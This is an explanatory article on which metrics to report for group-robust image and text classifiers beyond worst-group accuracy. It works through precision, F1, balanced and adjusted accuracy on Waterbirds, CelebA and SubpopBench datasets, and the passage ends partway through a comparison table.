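# Which Metrics to Report for Group-Robust Classifiers Beyond Worst-Group Accuracy

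## What is a group-robust classifier, and why is it judged by worst-group accuracy?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a photograph of a bird as waterbird or landbird. Most image classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they pick up features that correlate with the label in those examples, including features that do not determine it, which are called spurious attributes. A group-robust classifier is trained to stay accurate even on examples where the spurious attribute points to the wrong label.

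Researchers mostly rank group-robust classifiers by worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on whichever group of test examples the classifier handles worst. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) write in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* that the field evaluates group-robust training "almost entirely" this way. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), a typical recent example, uses WGA as its primary metric and also reports average accuracy.

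### Waterbirds and CelebA

The same two image datasets appear in nearly every paper on the subject. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one of them, Waterbirds, to contain a misleading cue. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help identify the bird.

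CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, usually used to train classifiers to distinguish blond hair from other hair colours. The spurious attribute is gender, which is naturally correlated with hair colour in the dataset. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond.

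In this literature, a group is all examples that share one label and one attribute value, such as waterbirds on land. An attribute group is all examples that share one attribute value, whatever their label, such as all birds on land. In the tables below, each cell is a group and each column is an attribute group. Each cell shows the number of training images, then the number of test images.

| Waterbirds | Land background | Water background |
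|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 / 2,255 | 184 / 2,255 |
| Waterbird | 56 / 642 | 1,057 / 642 |

| CelebA | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 / 9,767 | 66,874 / 7,535 |
| Blond | 22,880 / 2,480 | 1,387 / 180 |

These counts come from *SAGE* (2026), and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the same ones. Other sources can contain errors. For example, Idrissi and colleagues assign the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups, listing the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds on water.

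### Why ordinary training fails on the small groups

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the network with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss penalizes wrong or low-confidence predictions. Each example counts equally in this average, whatever its group. On Waterbirds, labeling each bird by its background (waterbird on water, landbird on land) is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so getting all of them wrong would barely raise the network's average loss.

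That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a large network can classify every training example correctly. The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in even the worst group. On new images, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, while their average accuracy was 97.3% and 94.8%. So the Waterbirds network had learned to classify the 56 training images of waterbirds on land in a way that did not generalize to new ones.

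Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that overparameterized networks rely on spurious features because training favors the solution that requires less memorization. On Waterbirds, a network that classifies by the background has to memorize only the 240 images that are exceptions, whereas one that classifies by the bird has to memorize the hard-to-recognize birds in every group, a share of the whole training set. In their simulations, a bigger model did worse on the worst group, but this effect disappeared when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

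They also proved a version of this for a linear model, but the theorem assumes that at most one training example in 2,001 goes against the cue, and in Waterbirds one in twenty does. The memorization explanation for real image data therefore depends on the experiments, which are consistent with it. On CelebA, widening the network raised worst-group error from 25.6% to above 60%, even though the training objective gave the small groups extra weight.

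ERM can still be a good method by its own standard. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, which implies that this reliance can lower test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data. The reliance becomes a problem when the mix of groups changes, or when someone cares about the small group for its own sake.

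### The standard remedies

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues implement it by giving each group a weight, raising the weights of groups with high loss during training, and updating the network on the weighted loss. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. It also requires strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, because once every training loss is close to zero, there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, GroupDRO had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as ERM, 41.1%. Making the penalty on large network weights a thousand times stronger raised it to 86.7%.

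Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally. Resampling balances the groups by changing which examples the network is trained on, either by drawing from the small groups more often or by subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, yet Idrissi and colleagues got a WGA of 89.1% with it, against 87.1% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, subsampling scored 85.6% and GroupDRO 86.9%. If the attribute hasn't been recorded, the same methods can balance the classes instead of the groups.

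Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network by ERM, then replace its final layer with one fitted on a small set in which every group is the same size. The idea came from an experiment on Waterbirds. Their ERM network had a WGA of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain from retraining mainly to the balance of the groups in the new data. When that data was as imbalanced as the training set, retraining did no better than ERM.

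| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| GroupDRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The DFR row comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. The other rows come from Sagawa and colleagues in 2019, who searched a wider range of training settings than the search behind the ERM figures above. GroupDRO loses 2 to 3.5 points of average accuracy but gains 28 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA.

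However, the ERM row may understate how well ERM can perform. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% for ERM on Waterbirds, close to the table's figure, but Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% by tuning ERM carefully and keeping the version with the best WGA on validation data. A robust method's gain over ERM therefore depends a good deal on how carefully the ERM baseline was tuned.

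### The basic metrics on ten images

Ten invented images can illustrate the few standard definitions needed for the rest of the subject. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning "more likely a waterbird".

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.80, 0.30 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.70, 0.55, 0.20 |
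| Landbirds on land | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 |

Someone has to pick a decision threshold to turn scores into predictions. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts "waterbird" for every image that scores above 0.5. If we treat "waterbird" as the positive class and ignore the backgrounds for now, the results fill a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix.

| | Predicted waterbird | Predicted landbird |
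|---|---|---|
| Actual waterbird | 3 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Actual landbird | 2 false positives | 4 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 7 of 10. The other metrics each use only part of the table:

- The base rate is the share of examples that are truly positive: 4/10, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of true positives that the classifier calls positive: 3/4, or 75%.
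- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the classifier calls positive: 2/6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right: 3/5, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 67%.

(The term "true positives" does double duty in the field. In the confusion matrix it means positives that the classifier caught, while in the definition of recall it means all examples that really are positive.)

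Recall and precision can also be computed for the negative class, landbirds. Landbird recall is 4/6, which is one minus the false positive rate, and landbird precision is 4/5.

Raising the threshold to 0.65 leaves three predicted waterbirds, two of them correct. Recall drops to 50%, the false positive rate drops to 17%, and precision rises to 67%, even though the network has not changed. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Four waterbirds and six landbirds make 24 pairs, and the waterbird scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

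### Worst-group accuracy is a recall

Now put the backgrounds back. For a group with label y and attribute value a, the group's accuracy is the share of its examples that the classifier gets right, and WGA is the smallest of these:

WGA = min over all groups (y, a) of P(prediction = y | label = y, attribute = a)

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies both waterbirds on water, 1 of 2 waterbirds on land, 1 of 3 landbirds on water, and all 3 landbirds on land. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is only 1/3.

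The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Every example in a group has the same true label. Being right about a landbird on water can only mean predicting "landbird", so the accuracy of that group is the share of landbirds, among images with water in them, that the classifier calls landbirds. That is the recall of landbirds within one attribute group. The same goes for every group and for any number of classes. With two classes and two backgrounds it comes to this:

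WGA = min(recall on land, recall on water, 1 − false positive rate on land, 1 − false positive rate on water)

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, also notes that WGA is a worst-case recall conditioned on the attribute and does not reflect precision or calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies).

Precision is missing because it mixes groups with different labels. Its denominator adds the positives classified correctly to the negatives classified as positive, so precision depends on how many positives and negatives the test set contains, while recall within a group does not. If the toy test set contained ten copies of every landbird instead of one, each group's accuracy would be unchanged, so WGA would stay at 1/3, but precision would fall from 3/5 to 3/23.

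### The case for WGA

WGA's main strength is also that it doesn't depend on group sizes. Suppose the classifier is deployed somewhere with a different mix of groups, such as a forest reserve where most waterbirds are on land. Its accuracy there is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by the new group shares, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. WGA is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every possible mix. No higher bound would hold, because one possible mix consists entirely of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues motivate GroupDRO with the same argument about losses, that the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups equals the loss of the worst single group.

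Average accuracy offers nothing comparable, and it isn't well defined until someone chooses a mix of groups, which WGA doesn't require. For example, the 97.0% for ERM on Waterbirds in the table above is a weighted average. Because the test set has a different mix from the training set, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set.

The guarantee assumes that the examples within each group stay the same and only the groups' proportions change, so it would not hold for a new kind of forest background or blurrier photographs. It also covers only the groups that someone thought to define.

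The other argument for WGA is that it reveals when a classifier relies on the attribute. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on Waterbirds if its groups were mixed as in the training set, and 50% on the actual test set. Its WGA would be 0% in both cases. When the groups are groups of people, such a failure matters whatever the average accuracy, and Hill and colleagues cite medicine and criminal justice as the reason so much work has gone into raising WGA.

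A low WGA does not prove that the attribute is to blame. A CelebA classifier that answered "not blond" to every photograph would be right on 86.7% of the test set and have a WGA of 0%, without using gender at all. Blond men are hard to classify partly because they are men and partly because blond people of either gender are rare in the data. Rarity seems to matter a lot on CelebA. When Yang and colleagues resampled the training data to balance the classes, without using the attribute, WGA rose from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. Comparing all four group accuracies helps show which problem a classifier has. If it does badly on blond women as well as blond men, gender is not the main problem.

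WGA is therefore useful as a guarantee about accuracy, and accuracy within a group is recall. Someone who has to act on a positive prediction, such as a doctor with a flagged X-ray, wants to know how often such predictions are right. They can't work that out from a lower bound on the groups' recalls without also knowing the group sizes.

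## What is worst-group precision, and why can it fall when worst-group accuracy rises?

For the doctor with the flagged X-ray, precision is the chance that the flag is correct. Worst-group precision has two workable definitions. Both differ slightly from the lowest precision over the groups, which is the obvious counterpart of worst-group accuracy but is useless as a metric. Under either definition, worst-group precision can fall a long way while worst-group accuracy rises, because a classifier can catch more of a rare class by predicting it more often, and most of the extra predictions may be wrong.

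### Two versions of group precision

The group "waterbirds on land" contains only waterbirds, so every prediction of "waterbird" in it is correct. The classifier's precision in this group is therefore 100%, whether it recognizes one of the birds or all of them. In "landbirds on water", which contains only landbirds, every prediction of "waterbird" is wrong and the precision is 0%. Training can't change either number, because precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and when all members of a group have the same label, those predictions are either all correct or all wrong.

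To get a meaningful figure, one has to merge groups that have different labels. Worst-class precision ignores the attribute. It is the lowest precision over the classes, computed on the whole test set:

worst-class precision = min over classes y of P(label = y | prediction = y)

Worst-attribute precision keeps the attribute and merges the labels. It is the lowest precision for the positive class over the attribute groups:

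worst-attribute precision = min over attribute values a of P(label = positive | prediction = positive, attribute = a)

In the ten-image example, with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's precision is 3/5 for waterbirds and 4/5 for landbirds, so its worst-class precision is 60%. Two of its four "waterbird" predictions are right on images with water, and its only "waterbird" prediction on land is right, so its worst-attribute precision is 50%.

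The 60% is an average of the precisions on water and on land, weighted by the number of positive predictions on each (four on water and one on land). So precision for the positive class can't be lower than worst-attribute precision, but it can be much higher if the classifier makes few positive predictions in the attribute group with the worst precision. That tends to be the group where positives are rare, as blond hair is among the men in CelebA.

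SubpopBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, reports worst-class precision. In its results tables, "Worst Acc." is the lowest accuracy over groups, but "Worst Prec." is the lowest precision over classes. The tables therefore don't show whether a positive prediction is less likely to be correct for men than for women.

### When a classifier never predicts a class

If a classifier never predicts some class, its precision for that class is zero divided by zero. SubpopBench appears to record this as 0%. On its CXRMultisite dataset, where the task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, ERM has 98.3% accuracy, 0% worst-class precision and 50% balanced accuracy (the mean of the classes' recalls). A program that answered "no pneumonia" to every X-ray would get the same scores if 1.7% of the patients had pneumonia.

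GroupDRO has a worst-class precision of 12.7% on the same data. This doesn't show that robust training made positive predictions more reliable, because ERM apparently made none. Worst-class precision is also zero when a classifier makes only positive predictions. When Yang and colleagues withheld the attribute labels from training, a method called class-balanced loss had an accuracy of 1.7% on CXRMultisite, which is what calling every patient ill would produce. Its worst-class precision is 0% because it never predicts "healthy".

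Scoring these cases as zero is defensible, since neither classifier is useful. But a classifier that makes a hundred positive predictions and gets them all wrong also has a precision of 0%, which is a different problem. Marking the undefined cases in a table would let readers tell the two apart.

### Precision in terms of recall, false positives and the base rate

Suppose a test set has N examples, and let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. There are bN positives, and the classifier correctly calls brN of them positive. There are (1 − b)N negatives, and it wrongly calls (1 − b)fN of them positive. Dividing the correct positive predictions by all positive predictions, N cancels:

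precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

It is sometimes easier to work with the ratio of correct to incorrect positive predictions:

correct / incorrect = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor depends only on the test set and the second only on the classifier. On a given test set, precision therefore rises and falls with r/f. For example, a training method that doubles recall but triples the false positive rate lowers precision.

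WGA responds quite differently to the same change. With two classes, it is the smallest value of recall or 1 − f in any attribute group. When positives are rare, ERM tends to predict them too seldom, so the smallest value is usually a recall. Suppose the worst recall is 40% and the false positive rate is 1%. A new method could raise the false positive rate to 20% without lowering WGA, because 1 − f would still be 80%. If recall rose to 70% at the same time, WGA would rise by 30 points, while precision at a base rate of 10% would fall from 82% to 28%.

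*Some* precision does follow from a high WGA. If WGA is w, then every recall is at least w and every false positive rate is at most 1 − w, and putting these limits into the formula gives

precision ≥ b·w / (b·w + (1 − b)·(1 − w))

This guarantee holds for the whole test set, and for any attribute group if b is the base rate in that group. It is weak when b is small. The guaranteed precision reaches 50% only when w is at least 1 − b, so if a tenth of the examples are positive, a WGA of 90% guarantees that at least half of the positive predictions are right. Among the men in CelebA's test set, 2.3% are blond, so a WGA of 89% guarantees a precision of only 16% for that group.

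*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from their training data, uses WGA for CivilComments, a task of detecting toxic online comments. It adopted WGA in place of an earlier composite metric for simplicity, and acknowledges that WGA "treats false positives and false negatives equally." This equal treatment applies to error rates. At a base rate of 10%, there are nine negatives for each positive, so a one-point rise in the false positive rate produces nine times as many mistakes as a one-point drop in recall.

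### Predicting deaths from clinical notes

MIMICNotes, another SubpopBench dataset, shows how large the effect can be. The task is to predict whether a hospital patient will die, using the text that staff wrote in the first 48 hours of the stay. The attribute is gender. GroupDRO has a much higher WGA than ERM (72.6% versus 18.7%), but its worst-class precision is much lower (25.7% versus 63.1%).

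Yang and colleagues don't report recall or the false positive rate, but two of the metrics that they do report determine both:

accuracy = b·r + (1 − b)·(1 − f)

balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

The base rate follows from the class sizes. The shares of the two classes differ by 0.81, so the rarer class, the patients who die, makes up (1 − 0.81)/2, or about 9.5%. Solving the two equations for 1 − f gives

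1 − f = (accuracy − 2b × balanced accuracy) / (1 − 2b)

For ERM, the true negative rate is (0.911 − 0.19 × 0.599)/0.81, or 0.984, so the false positive rate is 1.6%. Recall is 2 × 0.599 − 0.984, or 21%. The same steps give the GroupDRO values in the table.

| MIMICNotes | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (reported) | 91.1% | 76.1% |
| Balanced accuracy (reported) | 59.9% | 76.5% |
| Recall (derived) | 21% | 77% |
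| False positive rate (derived) | 1.6% | 24% |
| Dying patients flagged, per 1,000 patients | 20 | 73 |
| Surviving patients flagged, per 1,000 patients | 14 | 217 |
| Precision from the formula | 59% | 25% |
| Worst-class precision (reported) | 63.1% | 25.7% |

Recall grew by a factor of 3.6 and the false positive rate by a factor of 15. Per thousand patients, GroupDRO catches 53 more of the 95 who die and raises 203 more false alarms.

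The formula's estimate for ERM is about four points too low, apparently because of the base rate. In another of the benchmark's tables, one method has zero recall and 90.2% accuracy on MIMICNotes, which implies that 9.8% of the test patients die. With b = 0.098, the formula gives 64% and 26%, close to the reported values. ERM's false positive rate is so small that a slight change in b, or rounding in the reported figures, noticeably changes its precision.

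Gender has little to do with these results. Death and gender are almost unrelated in the data (Cramér's V is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). ERM's recall is about 21% overall and 18.7% in the worst group, so it misses most deaths among both men and women. GroupDRO mainly made the network predict death more often, for 29% of patients instead of 3.5%, while AUROC stayed about the same (85.3% and 85.0%).

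Which classifier is better depends on what happens to a flagged patient. Catching 77% of deaths may justify three false alarms for each correct one if a nurse takes a second look, but probably not if the flag leads to risky treatment. GroupDRO's predictions of survival are also more reliable than ERM's. The reported average of the two classes' precisions implies that 96.9% of the patients GroupDRO predicts will survive do survive, compared with 92.1% for ERM. Worst-class precision doesn't reflect this improvement because it covers only the class with the lower precision.

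### What SubpopBench found

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models for SubpopBench. Six of the 12 datasets consist of images, two of general text and four of medical data (three of chest X-rays, plus MIMICNotes). For each of the 20 methods on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of training settings, then retrained with the best one from three random starting points. The tables give the mean and spread of the three runs for ten metrics.

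Yang and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against other metrics and found that some rise with it, such as the average accuracy over equally weighted groups. Worst-class precision, however, had a strong negative linear correlation with worst-group accuracy. They call this a "fundamental tradeoff" and consider it alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

The next table compares ERM with GroupDRO on the seven two-class datasets where ERM predicts both classes, and includes the lowest F1 over the classes. These models had group labels in training. Yang and colleagues selected them by WGA on the test set, so the WGA figures are a best case, and the selection did not favour precision.

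| Dataset | Share of the rarer class | WGA, ERM → GroupDRO | Worst-class precision, ERM → GroupDRO | Worst-class F1, ERM → GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 43.5% | 82.6 → 85.6 | 90.6 → 90.0 | 90.7 → 90.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 40% | 68.9 → 74.4 | 71.1 → 68.7 | 73.6 → 72.7 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 69.5 → 78.1 |
| CivilComments | 17.5% | 63.7 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 49.6 | 63.1 → 60.3 |
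| CelebA | 15% | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 83.1 → 74.9 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10% | 50.2 → 74.5 | 37.6 → 28.3 | 44.6 → 41.7 |
| MIMICNotes | 9.5% | 18.7 → 72.6 | 63.1 → 25.7 | 31.2 → 38.6 |

WGA rises on all seven datasets, and precision falls on all but Waterbirds. Among the other six, GroupDRO loses 1% of ERM's precision on MetaShift, 3% on MIMIC-CXR, 14% on CivilComments, 20% on CelebA, 25% on CheXpert and 59% on MIMICNotes. The loss grows as the positive class gets rarer, as the formula predicts. Six datasets are not many, though, and rarity may not be the only cause. ERM's WGA is also lowest where the rarer class is smallest, so GroupDRO had more to change there.

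On CelebA, most of the people affected by switching from ERM to GroupDRO are outside the group that GroupDRO is supposed to help. ERM's worst group must be the blond men, because every other group is so large that 62.6% accuracy in it would have pulled the overall figures well below those reported. GroupDRO recognizes at least 47 more of the test set's 180 blond men than ERM does. Solving for recall and the false positive rate as before gives about 130 more people correctly labeled as blond in total, and about 870 more wrongly labeled as blond.

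Interpreting the 28.3% for CheXpert requires knowing that Yang and colleagues label a chest X-ray positive when it shows no illness. If the healthy class is the rarer one, as seems likely for an archive of hospital X-rays, then 72% of the patients GroupDRO clears are ill, up from 62% for ERM. A doctor would want to know this before using the classifier to decide whose scans can wait.

### Conflicting figures in the benchmark

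SubpopBench contains two sets of WGA values for MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite, and the conflict between them remains unexplained. ERM's WGA on MIMICNotes is 83.1% in the summary table for all datasets but 18.7% in the detailed MIMICNotes table. On CXRMultisite, the corresponding figures are 50.1% and 0.0%.

The 83.1% can't be the WGA of the model in the detailed table, because that model's average accuracy over equally weighted groups is 59.7%, and the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their average. The 18.7% also fits the recall of 21% derived above, whereas 83.1% would require the network to catch most deaths. The detailed figures are therefore better to use, although they also contain an oddity. ERM does better when its settings are chosen by validation WGA (24.2%) than by test WGA (18.7%), even though choosing by test WGA should give the best result.

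The doubtful numbers also affect the summary tables, which average WGA over the 12 datasets. Anyone who looked only at the summary would conclude that ERM handles MIMICNotes nearly as well as GroupDRO (83.7%), and would see no reason for their precision to differ much.

### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Raising WGA doesn't mathematically require lowering precision, since a perfect classifier scores 100% on both. Actual methods don't have to trade one for the other on Waterbirds either. DFR raises WGA from ERM's 69.1% to 91.0%, and worst-class precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. In Yang and colleagues' detailed table for Waterbirds, all 18 methods other than ERM beat it on both metrics. ERM did unusually badly there, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points in WGA, but the pattern doesn't depend on ERM alone. Across all 19 methods in the table, the correlation between WGA and worst-class precision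 is +0.79.

The same calculation on the other datasets mostly supports the trade-off. The correlation is −0.58 on CelebA, −0.64 on MIMICNotes and −0.16 on CheXpert, each weakened by a single failed method. On MIMICNotes, for example, DFR has a WGA of 6.7% and a precision of 7.3%, and its accuracy varies widely between runs. Without the failed method on each dataset, the correlations are −0.94, −0.99 and −0.72. Among methods that train properly, the trade-off is therefore consistent on these three datasets, but it is absent on Waterbirds.

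The derived error rates suggest why. On Waterbirds, ERM recognizes 81% of waterbirds and mistakes 15% of landbirds for waterbirds, while DFR recognizes 92% and mistakes 7.5%. A network that relies on the background misses waterbirds on land and calls landbirds on water waterbirds. Making it rely on the bird instead reduces both errors, so r rises and f falls. MIMICNotes had no misleading cue to remove, so GroupDRO could raise recall only by predicting death more often.

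But the good result on Waterbirds also depends on the test set, where, unlike in the training set, the background does not help to predict the type of bird. A classifier that used only the background would have a WGA of 0%. Its precision for waterbirds would be 22% on the test set, where water appears behind 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds, but 85% in a population mixed like the training set, with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water. DFR, with a WGA of 91%, would have a lower precision in that population, about 79%, assuming that it makes errors at the same rate on both backgrounds.

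CelebA is closer to this second case because its test set has group proportions similar to those of its training set. Gender therefore still helps predict hair colour at test time, and a method that makes the network rely on gender less loses useful information. The trade-off is likely when the positive class is rare and the test data preserve the correlation, as in many real applications, but it is not fundamental.

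### F1 as a compromise

Reporting F1 is a common way to avoid choosing between precision and recall. As their harmonic mean, it stays close to the smaller of the two, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. In terms of the same three quantities as before,

F1 = 2·b·r / (b + b·r + (1 − b)·f)

F1 can rise or fall when WGA rises. On Waterbirds, DFR improves both precision and recall, raising worst-class F1 from ERM's 69.5% to 84.1%. GroupDRO lowers worst-class F1 on CelebA (83.1% to 74.9%) and CheXpert (44.6% to 41.7%), but raises it on MIMICNotes (31.2% to 38.6%), the dataset where precision fell the most. ERM's recall there was so low that a 56-point gain in recall outweighed a 37-point loss in precision.

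Those two F1 scores are only seven points apart, but the classifiers make different kinds of errors. One misses four in five deaths but is usually right when it predicts one, while the other catches three in four, but most of the deaths it predicts don't occur. LISA, a method that trains on blends of examples, falls between them, with a WGA of 58.0% and a precision of 35.7%. It has the highest F1 on MIMICNotes, 44.5%.

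F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does, so a change in the base rate can reverse how classifiers rank. The following table applies the recall and false positive rate of the two MIMICNotes classifiers to populations with different death rates.

| Base rate | Precision, ERM | Precision, GroupDRO | F1, ERM | F1, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| 9.5% | 59% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
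| 1% | 12% | 3% | 15% | 6% |

GroupDRO's F1 is much higher than ERM's when half of the patients die, but less than half of ERM's when one in a hundred does. ERM has the higher F1 once the death rate falls below about 6.6%. Each classifier stays the same across the three rows, and WGA would favour GroupDRO in all of them. An F1 score measured on a test set with artificially balanced classes is therefore little help in choosing a classifier for a hospital where few patients die.

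## How do balanced accuracy and adjusted accuracy behave when classes and groups are unequal in size?

Balanced accuracy and adjusted accuracy don't change with the base rate as F1 and precision do, so they are easier to compare across test sets with different class sizes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class recalls, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Adjusted accuracy does the same for groups by taking the mean of their accuracies. The two are always equal on Waterbirds, but they can differ by 40 points on a test set where the label and the attribute are strongly correlated, because a classifier that uses only the attribute can then have a high balanced accuracy.

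### Three weightings of the same group accuracies

Average, balanced and adjusted accuracy are all weighted means of the group accuracies. Suppose the test set has N examples, of which n(y) have label y and n(y, a) have both label y and attribute value a. With C classes and K attribute values, the weight of group (y, a) is

- n(y, a) / N in average accuracy,
- 1/C × n(y, a) / n(y) in balanced accuracy,
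- 1/C × 1/K in adjusted accuracy.

The balanced weight has two factors because balanced accuracy takes two averages. It first averages the accuracies of the groups in each class, weighted by group size, to get the class's recall. It then averages the recalls of the C classes, giving each a weight of 1/C. The usual citation is *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Brodersen, Ong and colleagues, 2010). The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* also defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recalls.

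On the CelebA test set the weights are very different:

| Group | Test images | Weight in average accuracy | Weight in balanced accuracy | Weight in adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 48.9% | 28.2% | 25% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 37.7% | 21.8% | 25% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 12.4% | 46.6% | 25% |
| Blond men | 180 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 25% |

A classifier that misclassified every blond man and no one else would have an average accuracy of 99.1%, a balanced accuracy of 96.6% and an adjusted accuracy of 75%. Balancing the classes gives blond people half of the total weight, but nearly all of that half goes to blond women.

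### When balanced and adjusted accuracy coincide

The balanced and adjusted weights are the same when n(y, a) / n(y) = 1/K for every group, which means that each class is spread evenly over the K attribute values. Balanced and adjusted accuracy are then equal for every classifier, even if the classes differ in size.

The Waterbirds test set meets the condition, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Sagawa and colleagues split the birds this way because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure well. In Yang and colleagues' detailed Waterbirds table, balanced and adjusted accuracy are identical for all 19 methods, ranging from 83.1% for ERM to 92.1% for DFR, so reporting both is redundant on this dataset. The ten-image example is also split evenly, and both measures are 71%, compared with an average accuracy of 70%.

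Average and balanced accuracy are equal when the classes are the same size. For example, on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three classes of nearly equal size, ERM has an average and a balanced accuracy of 80.9% but an adjusted accuracy of 79.7%. All three measures are equal when every group is the same size.

With two classes and two attribute values, the gap between balanced and adjusted accuracy has a simple form. Let s(y) be the share of class y that has the first attribute value, and let d(y) be how much more accurate the classifier is on that part of the class than on the rest. Then

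balanced − adjusted = ½ × sum over the two classes of (s(y) − ½) × d(y)

A class contributes to the gap between balanced and adjusted accuracy only if its groups differ in size and the classifier does better on one than on the other. On MIMICNotes, ERM does about equally well for men and women, so its balanced accuracy (59.9%) and adjusted accuracy (59.7%) are almost the same. Balanced accuracy is higher than adjusted accuracy when the classifier does better on the larger group in each class, as happens when it relies on a correlation present in both the training and test sets.

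### A classifier that only detects the hospital

CXRMultisite has an extreme version of such a correlation. Yang and colleagues combined X-rays from a hospital in Boston and one at Stanford, and discarded images until 90% of the pneumonia patients came from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford. About 1.7% of all patients have pneumonia, so 10,000 patients would divide up roughly like this:

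| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 153 | 983 |
| Stanford | 17 | 8,847 |

Suppose a classifier identifies only the hospital, perhaps from the look of the scans, and predicts pneumonia for every Boston patient and "healthy" for every Stanford patient. Its balanced accuracy is 90% because 90% of pneumonia patients are from Boston and 90% of healthy patients are from Stanford. But its accuracy is 100% for Boston patients with pneumonia and healthy Stanford patients, and 0% for the other two groups, so its adjusted accuracy is 50% and its WGA is 0%.

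The classifier's AUROC is also 0.90. It scores every Boston patient 1 and every Stanford patient 0. Draw one patient with pneumonia and one healthy patient at random. The chance that the first is from Boston and the second from Stanford is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the classifier ranks that pair correctly. The chance that both come from the same hospital is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. These pairs are ties and count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. It equals the balanced accuracy because the scores take only two values. For any such classifier with recall r and false positive rate f, the same calculation gives

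AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½ × [r·f + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = (r + 1 − f) / 2

Several trained networks in SubpopBench have almost exactly this profile. The next table compares the imaginary classifier with BSoftmax, a method that corrects a network's outputs for class sizes, and with GroupDRO trained without attribute labels.

| | Hospital detector (calculated) | BSoftmax | GroupDRO, no attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
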